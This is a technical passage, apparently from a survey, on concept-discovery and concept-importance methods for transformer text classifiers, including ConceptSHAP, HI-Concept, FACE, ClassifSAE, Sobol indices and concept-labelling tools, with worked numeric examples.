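Garg and colleagues proposed CLVQ-VAE as an alternative to LACOAT's clusters. It learns concepts while predicting a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. A transformer layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so several layers contain much of the same information. Concepts that help predict layer 12 from layer 8 should capture the information that the classifier carries forward and builds on.

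The method keeps a "codebook" of, for example, 400 concept vectors. It slightly adjusts each layer-8 vector and replaces it with the nearest codebook vector. During training it instead draws one of the five nearest at random, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook comes into use. A decoder, itself a small transformer, then predicts the layer-12 vectors. The loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 ‖z − e‖²

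where y is the real layer-12 vector, ŷ the prediction, z the adjusted layer-8 vector and e its codebook vector. The second term keeps the adjusted vectors close to the codebook. The codebook vectors move towards the running average of the vectors assigned to them, much like the centres in K-means.

The decoder also receives the original layer-8 information through a side channel. Garg and colleagues intend this channel to carry minor details and leave the codebook free for high-level concepts. But with this channel, the decoder could predict layer 12 accurately even if the codebook missed something important.

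Garg and colleagues compared methods by removing a concept's direction from each text's layer-8 vector and measuring how much this lowered the accuracy of a probe, a separate classifier trained on the unmodified vectors. For each text, they chose the concept assigned to its most influential token. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE caused the lowest accuracy in five and LACOAT's clustering in three. Versions of CLVQ-VAE and SAEs shared the other four.

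This is only modest evidence. The test uses a separate probe instead of the model's own head, so it shows which information a vector contains, not what the model does with it. Lower accuracy is also not always better. On film reviews, the probe's accuracy for RoBERTa fell from about 87% to 6%. Removing all information about the class should leave accuracy near 50%, so at 6% the information was still there but reversed.

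A study with people gave clearer results. Fourteen annotators saw only word clouds of the concepts for 19 film reviews and guessed the model's prediction for each. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering; random guessing would give 50%. The difference is large, although 19 reviews is a small sample.

### Letting the classifier guide the search

Most of these methods find concepts without using the classifier's head, so they can use up some of their limited number of concepts on information that doesn't affect the decision. Transformers encode a lot of such information. In seven pretrained models, Sajjad and colleagues found that 44 to 72% of clusters matched categories such as word endings, parts of speech or groups of related words. A cluster of plural nouns may be real but irrelevant to whether a review is negative.

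A method that only looks for concepts associated with the prediction may choose a feature that the head uses or one that merely occurs alongside it in the activation. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare this to ice cream and sunburn, which are both more common in hot weather even though eating ice cream doesn't cause sunburn.

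Four methods address this by including the classifier's output in the training objective:

| Method | Link to the classifier's decision | Must rebuild the activation? | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | correct labels, through the head | no | concepts resemble real examples and differ from one another |
| HI-Concept | the classifier's output, through the head | yes | removing a concept changes the output |
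| FACE | the classifier's output, through the head | yes | no negative numbers |
| ClassifSAE | the classifier's predicted labels, through a separate linear classifier | yes | each concept is active in few texts |

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted concepts that were sufficient to recover a model's decisions. Their method compares an activation, scaled to length one, with each concept. The coefficient u_j is the dot product w_j · a if it exceeds a threshold β, and zero otherwise. A small neural network d turns the coefficients back into an activation for the head. The completeness of a set of concepts is

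η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

If a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time and predictions from its concepts alone are right 82% of the time, completeness is (0.82 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Training adjusts the concepts and d together to make the correct labels as likely as possible. Two further terms in the objective make the concepts easier to interpret. One rewards closeness between each concept and its nearest training examples, and the other penalises similarity between concepts.

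The method then uses Shapley values to divide the completeness among the m concepts:

s_j = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {j}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts, so s_j is the average increase in completeness when concept j joins a set. Yeh and colleagues illustrate why sets matter with a model whose answer depends on a combination of concepts. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept is present in half the inputs, independently of the other. Either concept alone gives chance accuracy and a completeness of 0, but together they give a completeness of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Scoring the concepts one at a time could make both look unimportant. With 20 concepts there are about a million sets, so in practice one has to sample them.

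The objective uses correct labels, which is a weakness when the goal is to explain the classifier. When the classifier makes a mistake, training pushes the concepts towards the right answer instead of the classifier's answer. The completeness score doesn't detect this. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of texts, so even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee identical predictions.

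### HI-Concept

Zhao and colleagues built HI-Concept on ConceptSHAP. They replaced the correct labels with the classifier's own output and added two terms. The first penalises the squared difference between the original activation a and the rebuilt one, d(u). The second, called the causal loss, rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

L_causal = − Σ_j Σ_x |P(d(u)) − P(d(u without concept j))|

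P is the class probabilities the head computes. The first sum runs over a random selection of concepts, and the second over all the training texts. Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign favours large changes.

On IMDB film reviews, Zhao and colleagues removed one concept at a time and measured how much this changed the share of BERT's predictions that the remaining concepts recovered. The average change was 9.5 percentage points for HI-Concept and 0.06 for ConceptSHAP. For a small transformer trained from scratch, the changes were 11.1 and 1.3 points. ConceptSHAP's concepts overlapped or hardly mattered, since removing one made almost no difference. HI-Concept's advantage is less surprising, because its training rewards nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

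The network d makes the results of both methods harder to interpret. Even with a linear head, d can combine concepts in any way, so the effect of "weak story" may depend on the other coefficients. Training also adjusts d, so a concept can gain impact because d has become highly sensitive to it, even if the original classifier is not.

### FACE

FACE, a variant of NMF by Bhusal and colleagues that adds a KL penalty on the predictions, avoids this problem because it still rebuilds activations as a plain sum of concepts. The usual NMF solvers don't work here because the penalty depends on the head, so FACE updates U and W by gradient descent and sets negative entries to zero after each step.

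Bhusal and colleagues justify the penalty with Pinsker's inequality. If p and q are the class probabilities from the original and the rebuilt activation, then

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 · KL)

A small KL divergence therefore guarantees similar predictions, but the guarantee is loose at the values these methods reached. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.40 with CRAFT's plain NMF and 0.22 with FACE. Even at 0.22, the inequality means the probabilities could differ by a total of 0.66 on average, where the maximum is 2.

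The best penalty weight λ varies between datasets, so users have to tune it for each classifier. On two datasets with many classes, a weight of 10⁻⁵ improved the agreement between the concepts and the network's decisions, while weights of 1,000 or more reduced it. On a dataset with four classes, the results kept improving as λ increased to about 100,000.

The penalty can change the explanation considerably. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on faces, which is plausible. They did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand. They applied FACE only to convolutional networks and warn that using it on transformers is not straightforward. One obstacle is that FACE needs non-negative activations.

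### ClassifSAE

ClassifSAE, by Le Bail and colleagues, starts from a TopK sparse autoencoder and sets aside a small group of units, for example 20, as the concepts. The remaining units help rebuild the activation but do not appear in the explanation. While the autoencoder trains, a linear classifier learns to reproduce the language model's predicted labels from the concept units alone. This pushes information about the decision into those units.

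A further penalty limits how many texts can activate the same unit. With the published settings, each training batch has 500 texts, and a unit may be active in 10% of them, or 50. For each unit, the method keeps the 50 highest coefficients and adds the rest to the loss. The complete loss is

0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × classifier loss + 0.01 × activation-rate penalty

Le Bail and colleagues tested the two additions separately. Adding the classifier made the concepts more influential, and adding the penalty made the texts that activate the same concept more alike. With 20 concepts and a limit of 10%, each text has about two active concepts on average, so the explanations are short.

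The linear classifier replaces the language model's own head during training. This takes much less compute, because the language model doesn't have to run once its activations are saved to disk. But a concept that helps the linear classifier may not influence the model's own head, so the user should still remove concepts and run that head on the result.

### The benefit and danger of guidance

Guidance helps when the number of concepts is small. Twenty concepts found without guidance may describe a review's length, topic and style before they describe its verdict. Guidance also gives a reason to prefer one dictionary over another when both rebuild the activations equally well. Bhusal and colleagues cite a proof that unsupervised methods cannot identify meaningful factors without a further assumption, and agreement with the classifier is a reasonable one.

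Guided concepts may just restate the label. For example, a method could return a single concept for a film classifier, equal to the classifier's predicted probability of "negative". A flexible network d could turn this number into a typical negative or positive activation. The head would then return the right class every time, completeness would be 1, and removing the concept would change many predictions. But the explanation would be useless, because we would learn only that the classifier labels a review negative when it gives "negative" a high probability.

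Requiring the concepts to reconstruct the activation discourages this solution, because one typical activation per class poorly approximates thousands of different ones. ConceptSHAP has no such requirement. ClassifSAE includes a reconstruction loss, but its weight is a hundred times smaller than that of the classifier loss. The two losses are on different scales, so their weights are not directly comparable.

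ClassifSAE's activation limit gives some extra protection against concepts that merely repeat a class. In AG News, whose news stories fall into four equally large classes, a concept that meant only "sport" would be active in 25% of texts and exceed the 10% limit. Concepts therefore have to be narrower than the classes. Le Bail and colleagues found, for example, separate concepts for technology companies and cybersecurity. The protection disappears with ten or more equally large classes, because a concept for an entire class then fits within the limit. The limit can also split a real concept that occurs in a third of all texts.

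A user can check whether a concept only restates the label by comparing its coefficients across texts with nearly the same predicted probability, such as reviews that the classifier gives a 99% probability of being negative. A concept that only restates the label will have almost the same coefficient in all of them, whereas "tired jokes" should have a high coefficient in some and zero in others. The user can also train the method once without guidance, and if "tired jokes" appears both with and without it, the guidance did not create the concept.

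### Costs and choice

Le Bail and colleagues measured training times on AG News, which has 120,000 training texts, using one Nvidia A100 GPU:

| Classifier | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 9 min | 11 min | 3 min |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 33 min | 56 min | 14 min |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 46 min | 84 min | 14 min |

All three methods worked from stored activations, so they also need one pass of the language model over the texts. At every training step, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept run the part of the model after the cut, and HI-Concept runs it again with concepts removed. The compute ClassifSAE needs depends mainly on the length of the activation.

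None of these times is prohibitive for a single classifier, but they matter more when a user repeats the training with several random seeds, layers or numbers of concepts. The table below compares the methods on practical points. Entries that give only "thousands" of texts are rules of thumb.

| Method | Activations | Texts | Number of concepts | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | zero or positive | thousands | about 10 to 25 per class | minutes |
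| K-means | any | thousands | any, but one per text | minutes |
| PCA, SVD | any | thousands | up to the length of the activation | minutes or less |
| ICA | any | thousands | tens; some runs with many concepts did not finish | minutes |
| LACOAT | any | at least 1,000 | hundreds | a lot of memory |
| Sparse autoencoder | any | tens of thousands | hundreds or thousands | a GPU and careful tuning |
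| FACE | zero or positive | about 1,000 per class | about 25 per class | small, but needs the head |
| ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept | any | tens of thousands | about 20 | up to 84 minutes in the test above |
| ClassifSAE | any | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 20 | up to 14 minutes in the test above |

For a finished transformer classifier with negative activations, ICA is a sensible first choice because it takes minutes and has few settings. If ICA's concepts are too blurred to name and there are at least 10,000 texts, ClassifSAE is worth the extra effort. A developer who can still retrain the classifier with a ReLU before the cut can use NMF, and try FACE's penalty if the rebuilt activations often change the classifier's predictions.

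## Measuring how much each concept counts

A concept's coefficient shows only how much of the concept the activation contains. Measuring how much the concept changes the classifier's decision also requires using the head.

### Present but unused

A concept can help rebuild an activation without mattering for the prediction. Fel and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. The photograph contains a lot of grass, and its activation may too, but the network may not use it to recognise the breed. Someone who sees "grass" high on a list of concepts can easily assume that the network relies on it. In CRAFT, they called this confirmation bias and scored importance separately to prevent it.

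The example with "tired jokes" (2, 0, 1) and "weak story" (0, 1, 1) shows how a concept can lose its influence. Suppose a linear head with weights θ = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and a constant of −2 computes the score for "negative", and the classifier labels a review negative when the score is above zero. One unit of "tired jokes" adds θ · w_1 = 2.5 to the score, and one unit of "weak story" adds θ · w_2 = 1.0. If the last weight were −0.5, a unit of "weak story" would add 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The concepts and coefficients would stay the same, because NMF does not use the head. Bhusal and colleagues add that NMF favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions separate the classes.

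Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that ranking concepts by how closely their coefficients track the classifier's output generally cannot determine what happens when someone changes a concept. In the four reviews used earlier, the third entry of the activation always equals the second plus half the first. A different head, θ′ = (0.5, −0.5, 1.5), therefore gives all four reviews the same scores as θ. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a unit with the direction (0, 0, 1). Adding this direction to an activation raises the score by 0.5 with θ and by 1.5 with θ′. No statistic based only on these activations and scores can distinguish the two heads. The same problem arises whenever an activation has more entries than there are texts.

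Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the language model Gemma-2-9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the unit ranked first by observed activations barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked unit raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards to make the point, but their wider results support it. Across four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases where removing a unit had an effect, compared with 17 to 35% for linear probes.

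Even a relevant concept can have little effect by itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight selected units in an image classifier. Suppressing a unit locally lowered the score of the true class by 0.007 on average, and suppressing it at every location lowered the score by 0.098. None of these suppressions changed the predicted class.

### Occlusion, insertion and gradient-times-input

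Three simple measures apply the ideas behind token attribution to concept coefficients. Write g for the score of one class and Wu for the activation rebuilt from the coefficients u:

- Insertion adds concept j to an empty activation: g(u_j w_j) − g(0)
- Occlusion removes it from the full one: g(Wu) − g(Wu − u_j w_j)
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the coefficient by the slope of the score: u_j · ∂g(Wu)/∂u_j

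The review with coefficients (1, 1) scores 2.5 + 1.0 − 2 = 1.5. Adding "tired jokes" to an empty activation raises the score from −2 to 0.5, so insertion gives 2.5. Removing "tired jokes" from the review lowers the score from 1.5 to −1, so occlusion also gives 2.5. Gradient-times-input multiplies the slope, 2.5, by the coefficient, 1, and gives the same result. For "weak story", all three measures give 1.0. Kůr and colleagues prove that the three measures always agree when both the head and the step that rebuilds the activation are affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. Each measure then equals u_j(θ · w_j), the concept's contribution.

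Contributions don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the concepts. Doubling w_1 halves u_1 and leaves their product unchanged. But the slope θ · w_1 doubles, so TCAV-style slopes are comparable between concepts only when the concept vectors are scaled to the same length.

"Removing" a concept means setting its coefficient to zero. With NMF, zero means that the concept is absent. PCA and ICA subtract the average activation first, so with them zero means an average amount of the concept. A contribution of 1.0 from "weak story" would then be measured relative to a typical review rather than one with no complaint about the story.

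### Sobol indices

Jourdan and colleagues measure importance in COCKATIEL by varying all the concepts at once. They use the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. The mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced indices of this kind in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli proposed the total version in 1996. The calculation works as follows:

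1. Draw a random number M_j between 0 and 1 for each concept. These numbers are called masks.
2. Multiply each coefficient u_j by its mask, rebuild the activation from the reduced coefficients, and run the head. Call the resulting score Y.
3. Repeat this with many sets of masks.
4. Estimate how much of the variance of Y comes from each concept's mask.

The total Sobol index of concept j is

S_Tj = E[Var(Y | M_∼j)] / Var(Y)

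where M_∼j stands for all the masks except M_j. The numerator keeps the other masks fixed, measures how much Y varies when only M_j changes, and averages this over the possible values of the other masks. An index of zero means that the concept has no effect on the score at any mask setting.

When the inputs are independent, the variance of Y splits into one part for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021, *sensobol*). The total index of concept j adds up every part that involves j, including its interactions with other concepts, while the first-order index counts only the part for j alone. With 20 concepts there are 2²⁰ − 1 parts, about a million, but the formula above gives the total index without computing each one.

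To estimate it, COCKATIEL uses a formula by Jansen. It needs two tables of masks, P and Q, each with N rows and one column per concept. For concept j, one makes a copy of P and replaces its column j with the one from Q. If Y_n is the score for row n of P and Y_n^(j) the score for the same row of the copy, then

S_Tj ≈ (1/2N) Σ_n (Y_n − Y_n^(j))² / Var(Y)

The two scores in each pair differ only in the mask of concept j. The formula divides by 2 because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. Suppose a row of P is (0.2, 0.9) and the same row of Q is (0.8, 0.4). For the review with coefficients (1, 1), the row from P gives a score of −0.6. Replacing only the first mask, for "tired jokes", with the one from Q raises the score to 0.9. Replacing only the second, for "weak story", lowers it to −1.1. Half the squared difference is therefore 1.125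 for "tired jokes" and 0.125 for "weak story". Over many rows, these values average 0.52 and 0.08.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, found Jansen's formula among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for approximating the true index values. Jourdan and colleagues combine it with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random masks with a sequence that covers the range of possible values more evenly, so the estimates converge sooner. Random numbers can give more accurate estimates when interactions among many inputs matter, but according to the *sensobol* paper, quasi-random numbers are the safest choice when the function's behavior is unknown.

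For N rows and r concepts, the method runs the head N(r + 1) times, which is 672 runs for 32 rows and 20 concepts. The encoder does not have to run again, and with a linear head each run is a single dot product.

### Why "tired jokes" counts for 71% or 86%

With a linear head there is no need to sample. For the review with coefficients (1, 1), Y = 2.5 M_1 + 1.0 M_2 − 2. A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, so the two concepts cause variances of 2.5²/12 and 1.0²/12. The 12 cancels, and the Sobol indices are 6.25/7.25 = 0.86 and 1/7.25 = 0.14. Measured by contribution, "tired jokes" has a share of only 2.5/3.5 = 71%. The table compares the two measures for three of the reviews:

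| Coefficients (jokes, story) | Score | Contributions | Share of contributions | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.0 | 71% and 29% | 0.86 and 0.14 |
| (2, 1) | 4.0 | 5.0 and 1.0 | 83% and 17% | 0.96 and 0.04 |
| (0, 2) | 0.0 | 0.0 and 2.0 | 0% and 100% | 0.00 and 1.00 |

The contribution measures how much of a review's score comes from its complaints about the jokes. The Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the score would come from those complaints if the strength of every concept varied at random between zero and its actual value.

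Sobol indices make strong concepts look more dominant and can hide many weak ones, because variance squares the contributions. If three concepts contribute 1.5 each and 17 others contribute 0.4 each, the three account for 40% of the total contribution but 71% of the Sobol indices. Squaring may partly explain why Jourdan and colleagues found that three of 20 concepts dominated each class of film reviews.

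Squaring also removes the sign of each contribution. If the review also praised the photography and this contributed −2.0, the three Sobol indices would be 0.56, 0.09 and 0.36. Praise would rank above "weak story" in importance for the label "negative", even though it counts against that label. Readers of Sobol scores therefore also need to check the sign of θ · w_j.

### When effects no longer add up

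All this assumes that the explained output is the class score before the softmax. The softmax is non-linear, so the effect of one concept on the class probability depends on the others. For two classes, with s as the difference between their scores, it gives 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s = 1.5 for the review with coefficients (1, 1), the probability of "negative" is 0.82, against 0.12 for an empty activation. The three measures now disagree about how to divide the difference of 0.70:

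| Measure | Tired jokes | Weak story | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The differences grow when the classifier is very confident. With coefficients (4, 2), the score is 10 and the probability is almost exactly 1. The curve is so flat there that gradient-times-input gives "tired jokes" an importance of only 0.0005, but removing that concept lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. A user who applies gradients to probabilities could therefore conclude that no concept mattered in the cases where the classifier is most confident.

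With more than two classes, a concept can also raise the probability of "sport" just by lowering the score of "business". *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining transformers, therefore explains scores instead of probabilities by default in its token-attribution module. Its concept module offers the gradient and gradient-times-input as importance measures. Scores are usually the better choice for concepts too, unless the user needs to explain a change in probability.

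Non-linear heads make concepts interact even before the softmax. In an extreme case, a head might respond only when both complaints are present, with the score u_1u_2. At coefficients (1, 1), insertion gives each concept 0, because neither has an effect alone. Occlusion gives each 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. The first-order Sobol indices are 0.43 each and the total indices 0.57 each. The total indices add up to 1.14 because both include the interaction, so a sum clearly above 1 is a useful sign that the concepts interact.

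The masks are sampled independently, but real concepts often depend on each other, so the masks can produce combinations of concepts that rarely occur in real reviews. A linear head treats these combinations like any other activation, but a non-linear head may respond to them in ways it never responds to real reviews, and the Sobol index includes that response.

### From one text to a whole class

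Each contribution describes a single text, so a class-wide explanation has to combine contributions across texts. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues use the largest gradient-times-input value that a concept reaches in any text of the class. This finds rare but decisive concepts, but it ranks a concept that contributes 5 in one review and 0 in all the others above one that contributes 2.5 in every review. An average would reverse that order. Averaging Sobol indices has a different drawback, because each text's indices are relative to that text's own variance. A review in which the concepts barely affect the score therefore counts as much as one in which they change it a lot.

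Fel and colleagues (2023) instead count how often each concept is the most important one in an image, which they call its prevalence. They also calculate its reliability, the network's accuracy on the images where that concept ranks first. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network was right only 40% of the time when "pile of round, yellow objects" ranked first, so a concept can be important to the classifier and still be a poor reason for its prediction.

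Removing a concept that represents the average activation can change the score a lot, and all these measures can rank it first. But if its contribution is nearly the same in every text, it can't explain why one review scores higher than another. The spread of a concept's contributions across texts is a better guide to these differences than their average.

### A theorem about the penultimate layer

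Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that four importance measures achieve the best possible results on three tests of faithfulness if the user cuts the classifier at the penultimate layer, so that only a linear layer remains. The measures are gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in place. Two of the tests track the classifier's score while removing concepts or adding them back in order of importance. The third, μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with each group's summed importance.

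The proof works because, with a linear head, each concept adds the same amount to the score whichever others are present. Adding concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution therefore gives the highest possible score at every step, and removing them in that order gives the lowest. For μFidelity, the drop in the score equals the sum of the removed contributions, so the correlation is exactly 1.

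Many measures become nearly identical at this layer:

| Measure | Importance of concept j with a linear head |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | θ · w_j, the same for every text |
| Gradient-times-input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients | u_j(θ · w_j) |
| RISE | half of u_j(θ · w_j), plus an amount that is the same for all concepts |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0 for every concept |

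The paper's derivation gives Integrated Gradients an extra factor of one half. This looks like a mistake, since the method's values must add up to the total change in the score, but it does not affect the ranking or the theorem.

The total Sobol index is not on the list of optimal measures. If all contributions are positive, it ranks concepts in the same order as the contributions do and does equally well on the first two tests. If some are negative, as with the praise for the photography, the order can be wrong. COCKATIEL splits RoBERTa just before a linear output layer. Plain contributions would take less compute there and keep their sign, and the theorem shows they are optimal. The Sobol index is more useful when the model is split at an earlier layer, where interactions between concepts matter.

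The theorem guarantees the best ranking of a given list of concepts, even if the list is bad. The tests also start from the rebuilt activation, so they don't measure how far its score is from the original activation's score.

### How far the rebuilt score can be off

Kůr and colleagues' bound on this difference, the reconstruction error times a constant, is part of a chain of inequalities:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

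All three errors are root mean squares over a set of texts. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the fidelity error is the difference between their scores. The completeness error is the smallest error any function could achieve when predicting the original scores from the coefficients alone. It cannot exceed the fidelity error, because one such function rebuilds the activation and runs the original head on it. L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in its input. For a single linear score, L is the length of θ.

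The activation a = (3, 1, 2) from the NMF example has a score of 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 2.50. Its coefficients are 1.44 and 0.78, which give contributions of 3.61 and 0.78 and a rebuilt score of 2.39, a gap of 0.11. The length of θ is √1.5 = 1.22 and the residual's length is 0.33, so the bound is 0.41. The gap is only about a quarter of the bound because most of the residual lies in directions that hardly affect this head. The head with weights (1, 2, −2), which reversed the decision in the earlier example, is the worst case because its weights point exactly along the residual, so the gap and the bound are both 1.0.

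The gap also grows with the size of the head's weights. Multiplying the original θ by 10 would leave the residual of a unchanged but increase the gap from 0.11 to 1.1.

Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50, an image network, with five decomposition methods and up to 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25 to 27% of the bound. Fitting new functions to predict the scores from the coefficients reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original head was already close to the best they could find.

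They also checked whether the contributions and the constant add up to the score. For the four methods that rebuild activations linearly, the sum matched the rebuilt score to within 0.00002. But the rebuilt score differed from the original by about 6, with at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes. So an explanation can fully account for the rebuilt classifier's score and still miss much of what the original computed. With a linear head, a simple remedy is to list the remainder as a separate item. For a, the list would be "tired jokes" 3.61, "weak story" 0.78, unexplained 0.11 and constant −2, which add up to the original 2.50.

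For non-linear heads or decoders, Kůr and colleagues add a term to the error bound that depends on how quickly the slope of the score changes. In their test with a non-linear decoder, the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it was of little practical use. Gradient-times-input attributions still summed to within 0.25 of the rebuilt score, while insertion was off by up to 3.5 and occlusion by up to 4.5.

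### Limits of the guarantees

These results would hold even if the concepts meant nothing. If an activation has n entries, n independent random directions would rebuild it exactly, so their completeness error would be zero and their contributions would add up perfectly. The two mixtures from the NMF example, (2, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3), rebuild a just as well as the original concepts do, but their contributions are 0.39 and 4.00. Tired jokes account for 82% of the total contribution with the original concepts, whereas with the mixtures, 91% comes from something one might call "bad writing".

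The guarantees also start at the activation, so they do not cover how the encoder computed it. Splitting the model at the last layer makes importance easiest to measure, but it leaves almost all of the transformer's computation in the encoder. A contribution of 3.61 from "tired jokes" means that the head responds strongly to that direction, but it does not show whether the encoder recognised a stale joke, reacted to the word "older" or picked up on the length of the review.

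## Working out what a concept means

A decomposition returns numbered directions, so an importance score for "concept 7" is of little use until someone knows what concept 7 stands for. All the methods for interpreting a concept look at which texts give it a high coefficient, but they differ in how long those texts are and who reads them.

### Top excerpts and top words

The method that takes the least computation is to sort the excerpts by their coefficients, which the decomposition has already produced, and read the ten or twenty highest. The reader looks for something that these excerpts share and that excerpts with a coefficient near zero lack. Without the near-zero excerpts for comparison, a reader could easily name a concept "complaint" when every excerpt in the collection is a complaint.

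Poché and colleagues use single words instead of excerpts. Their method, Concept Maximally Activating Words (CMAW), runs each reasonably frequent word in the dataset through the encoder by itself. It then lists the five words with the highest coefficient for each concept, plus the five lowest if the decomposition allows negative coefficients. One pass over the vocabulary is enough for all the concepts, so adding more concepts doesn't require more encoder runs.

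These are four of the lists for T5+, the classifier that sorts short biographies by occupation:

| Concept | Top five words | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth | dentist |
| 3 | faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london | teacher |
| 13 | resolution, perception, globalization, welcome, impaction | professor |
| 14 | patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india | dentist |

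Concept 12 is easy to name, but concept 13 is nearly impossible to name. Concept 14 seems to represent Indian names and places, which would mean that the classifier treats them as evidence that someone is a dentist. That would be a serious finding, but the list isn't enough to establish it. Concept 14 also contributed to the prediction for a biography that begins "He is especially interested in dental procedures", so it may mix Indian names with something about dentistry. Poché and colleagues score a concept by its largest effect in any text of the class, so a single biography could be enough to put concept 14 on the list for dentists.

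A single word is also an odd input for a classifier trained on whole texts, and no word list can show a concept such as sarcasm or faint praise. Interpreto's *Concept Interpretations*, which documents the library's naming tools, includes a CMAW example for a BERT film classifier in which one concept's words are "bad", "bad." with a full stop, "hackneyed", "clichéd" and "cannibal". The duplicate takes up one of the five places, and it is unclear whether "cannibal" indicates horror films or nothing in particular.

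### Masking words in a sentence

COCKATIEL looks for the relevant words inside their sentences. For sentence i with activation a_i, Jourdan and colleagues calculate the coefficient of concept k as

u_ik = argmin_{u ≥ 0} ½ ‖a_i − u w_k‖²

They then mask word or clause j, run the changed sentence through the encoder and calculate the coefficient again. The score of j for concept k is the drop:

φ(k, i, j) = u_ik − u_ik(without j)

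In the highlighted sentences, each word has the colour of its highest-scoring concept, and darker colours mean higher scores. Masking single words gives finer detail, but whole clauses are often easier to interpret, so Jourdan and colleagues recommend trying both. Masking every word once takes 4,000 encoder runs for 20 concepts with ten 20-word sentences each.

The formula fits each concept separately, which overstates the amounts of concepts that overlap. In the NMF example with a = (3, 1, 2), it gave "weak story" 1.5 instead of 0.78. Adding both concepts in their separately fitted amounts would give (3.2, 1.5, 3.1), which exceeds the real activation in every entry.

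The error carries over to the word scores. Suppose that masking one clause removes exactly one unit of "tired jokes" from the activation, and that masking the word "script" removes 0.6 units of "tired jokes" and 0.5 of "weak story":

| Masked | Fitted together: jokes, story | Fitted separately: jokes, story |
|---|---|---|
| the clause about jokes | 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| "script" | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

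With separate fits, the clause about jokes also appears to express "weak story", and the word "script" changes from the colour for "tired jokes" to the colour for "weak story". This is partly because the two directions have different lengths. Scaling both to length one would give "script" the right colour here, but the clause would still get a false score for "weak story".

Later software avoids the problem. Interpreto's version of Jourdan and colleagues' method uses one encoder to compute the coefficients of all the concepts together for each activation. Its solver comes from another library. That library's documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, describes rebuilding the activation from these coefficients, which only works if they come from a joint fit. Poché and colleagues also fit all the concepts together when they apply NMF to new texts. It remains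 unclear which calculation produced the coloured sentences in the 2023 paper. Anyone programming the method from the printed formula should replace it with the joint fit.

The masking step also needs care. Jourdan and colleagues describe it both as removing the word and as replacing its token with a zero. Removing a word moves all the later words forward by one position. Replacing its token with 0 keeps their positions but, in RoBERTa's vocabulary, puts a start-of-text marker in the gap. A different error appeared in code proposed for adding the method to Xplique, another explanation library. A reviewer noticed that when the user asked to mask only "cat" and "garden" in "My cat is in the garden.", the code compared the full sentence with the single words "garden" and "cat", so the scores would have reflected the loss of almost the entire sentence. Printing a few masked sentences before trusting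 the highlights is a quick way to catch such errors.

### Labels from a language model

Someone still has to name each concept from its highlighted words. Poché and colleagues tried to automate this with o1 Concept Alignment (o1CA). They asked OpenAI's o1 model for labels that might suit the task and for sentences that express each label. They then ran the sentences through the encoder and gave each discovered concept the label whose sentences activated it most.

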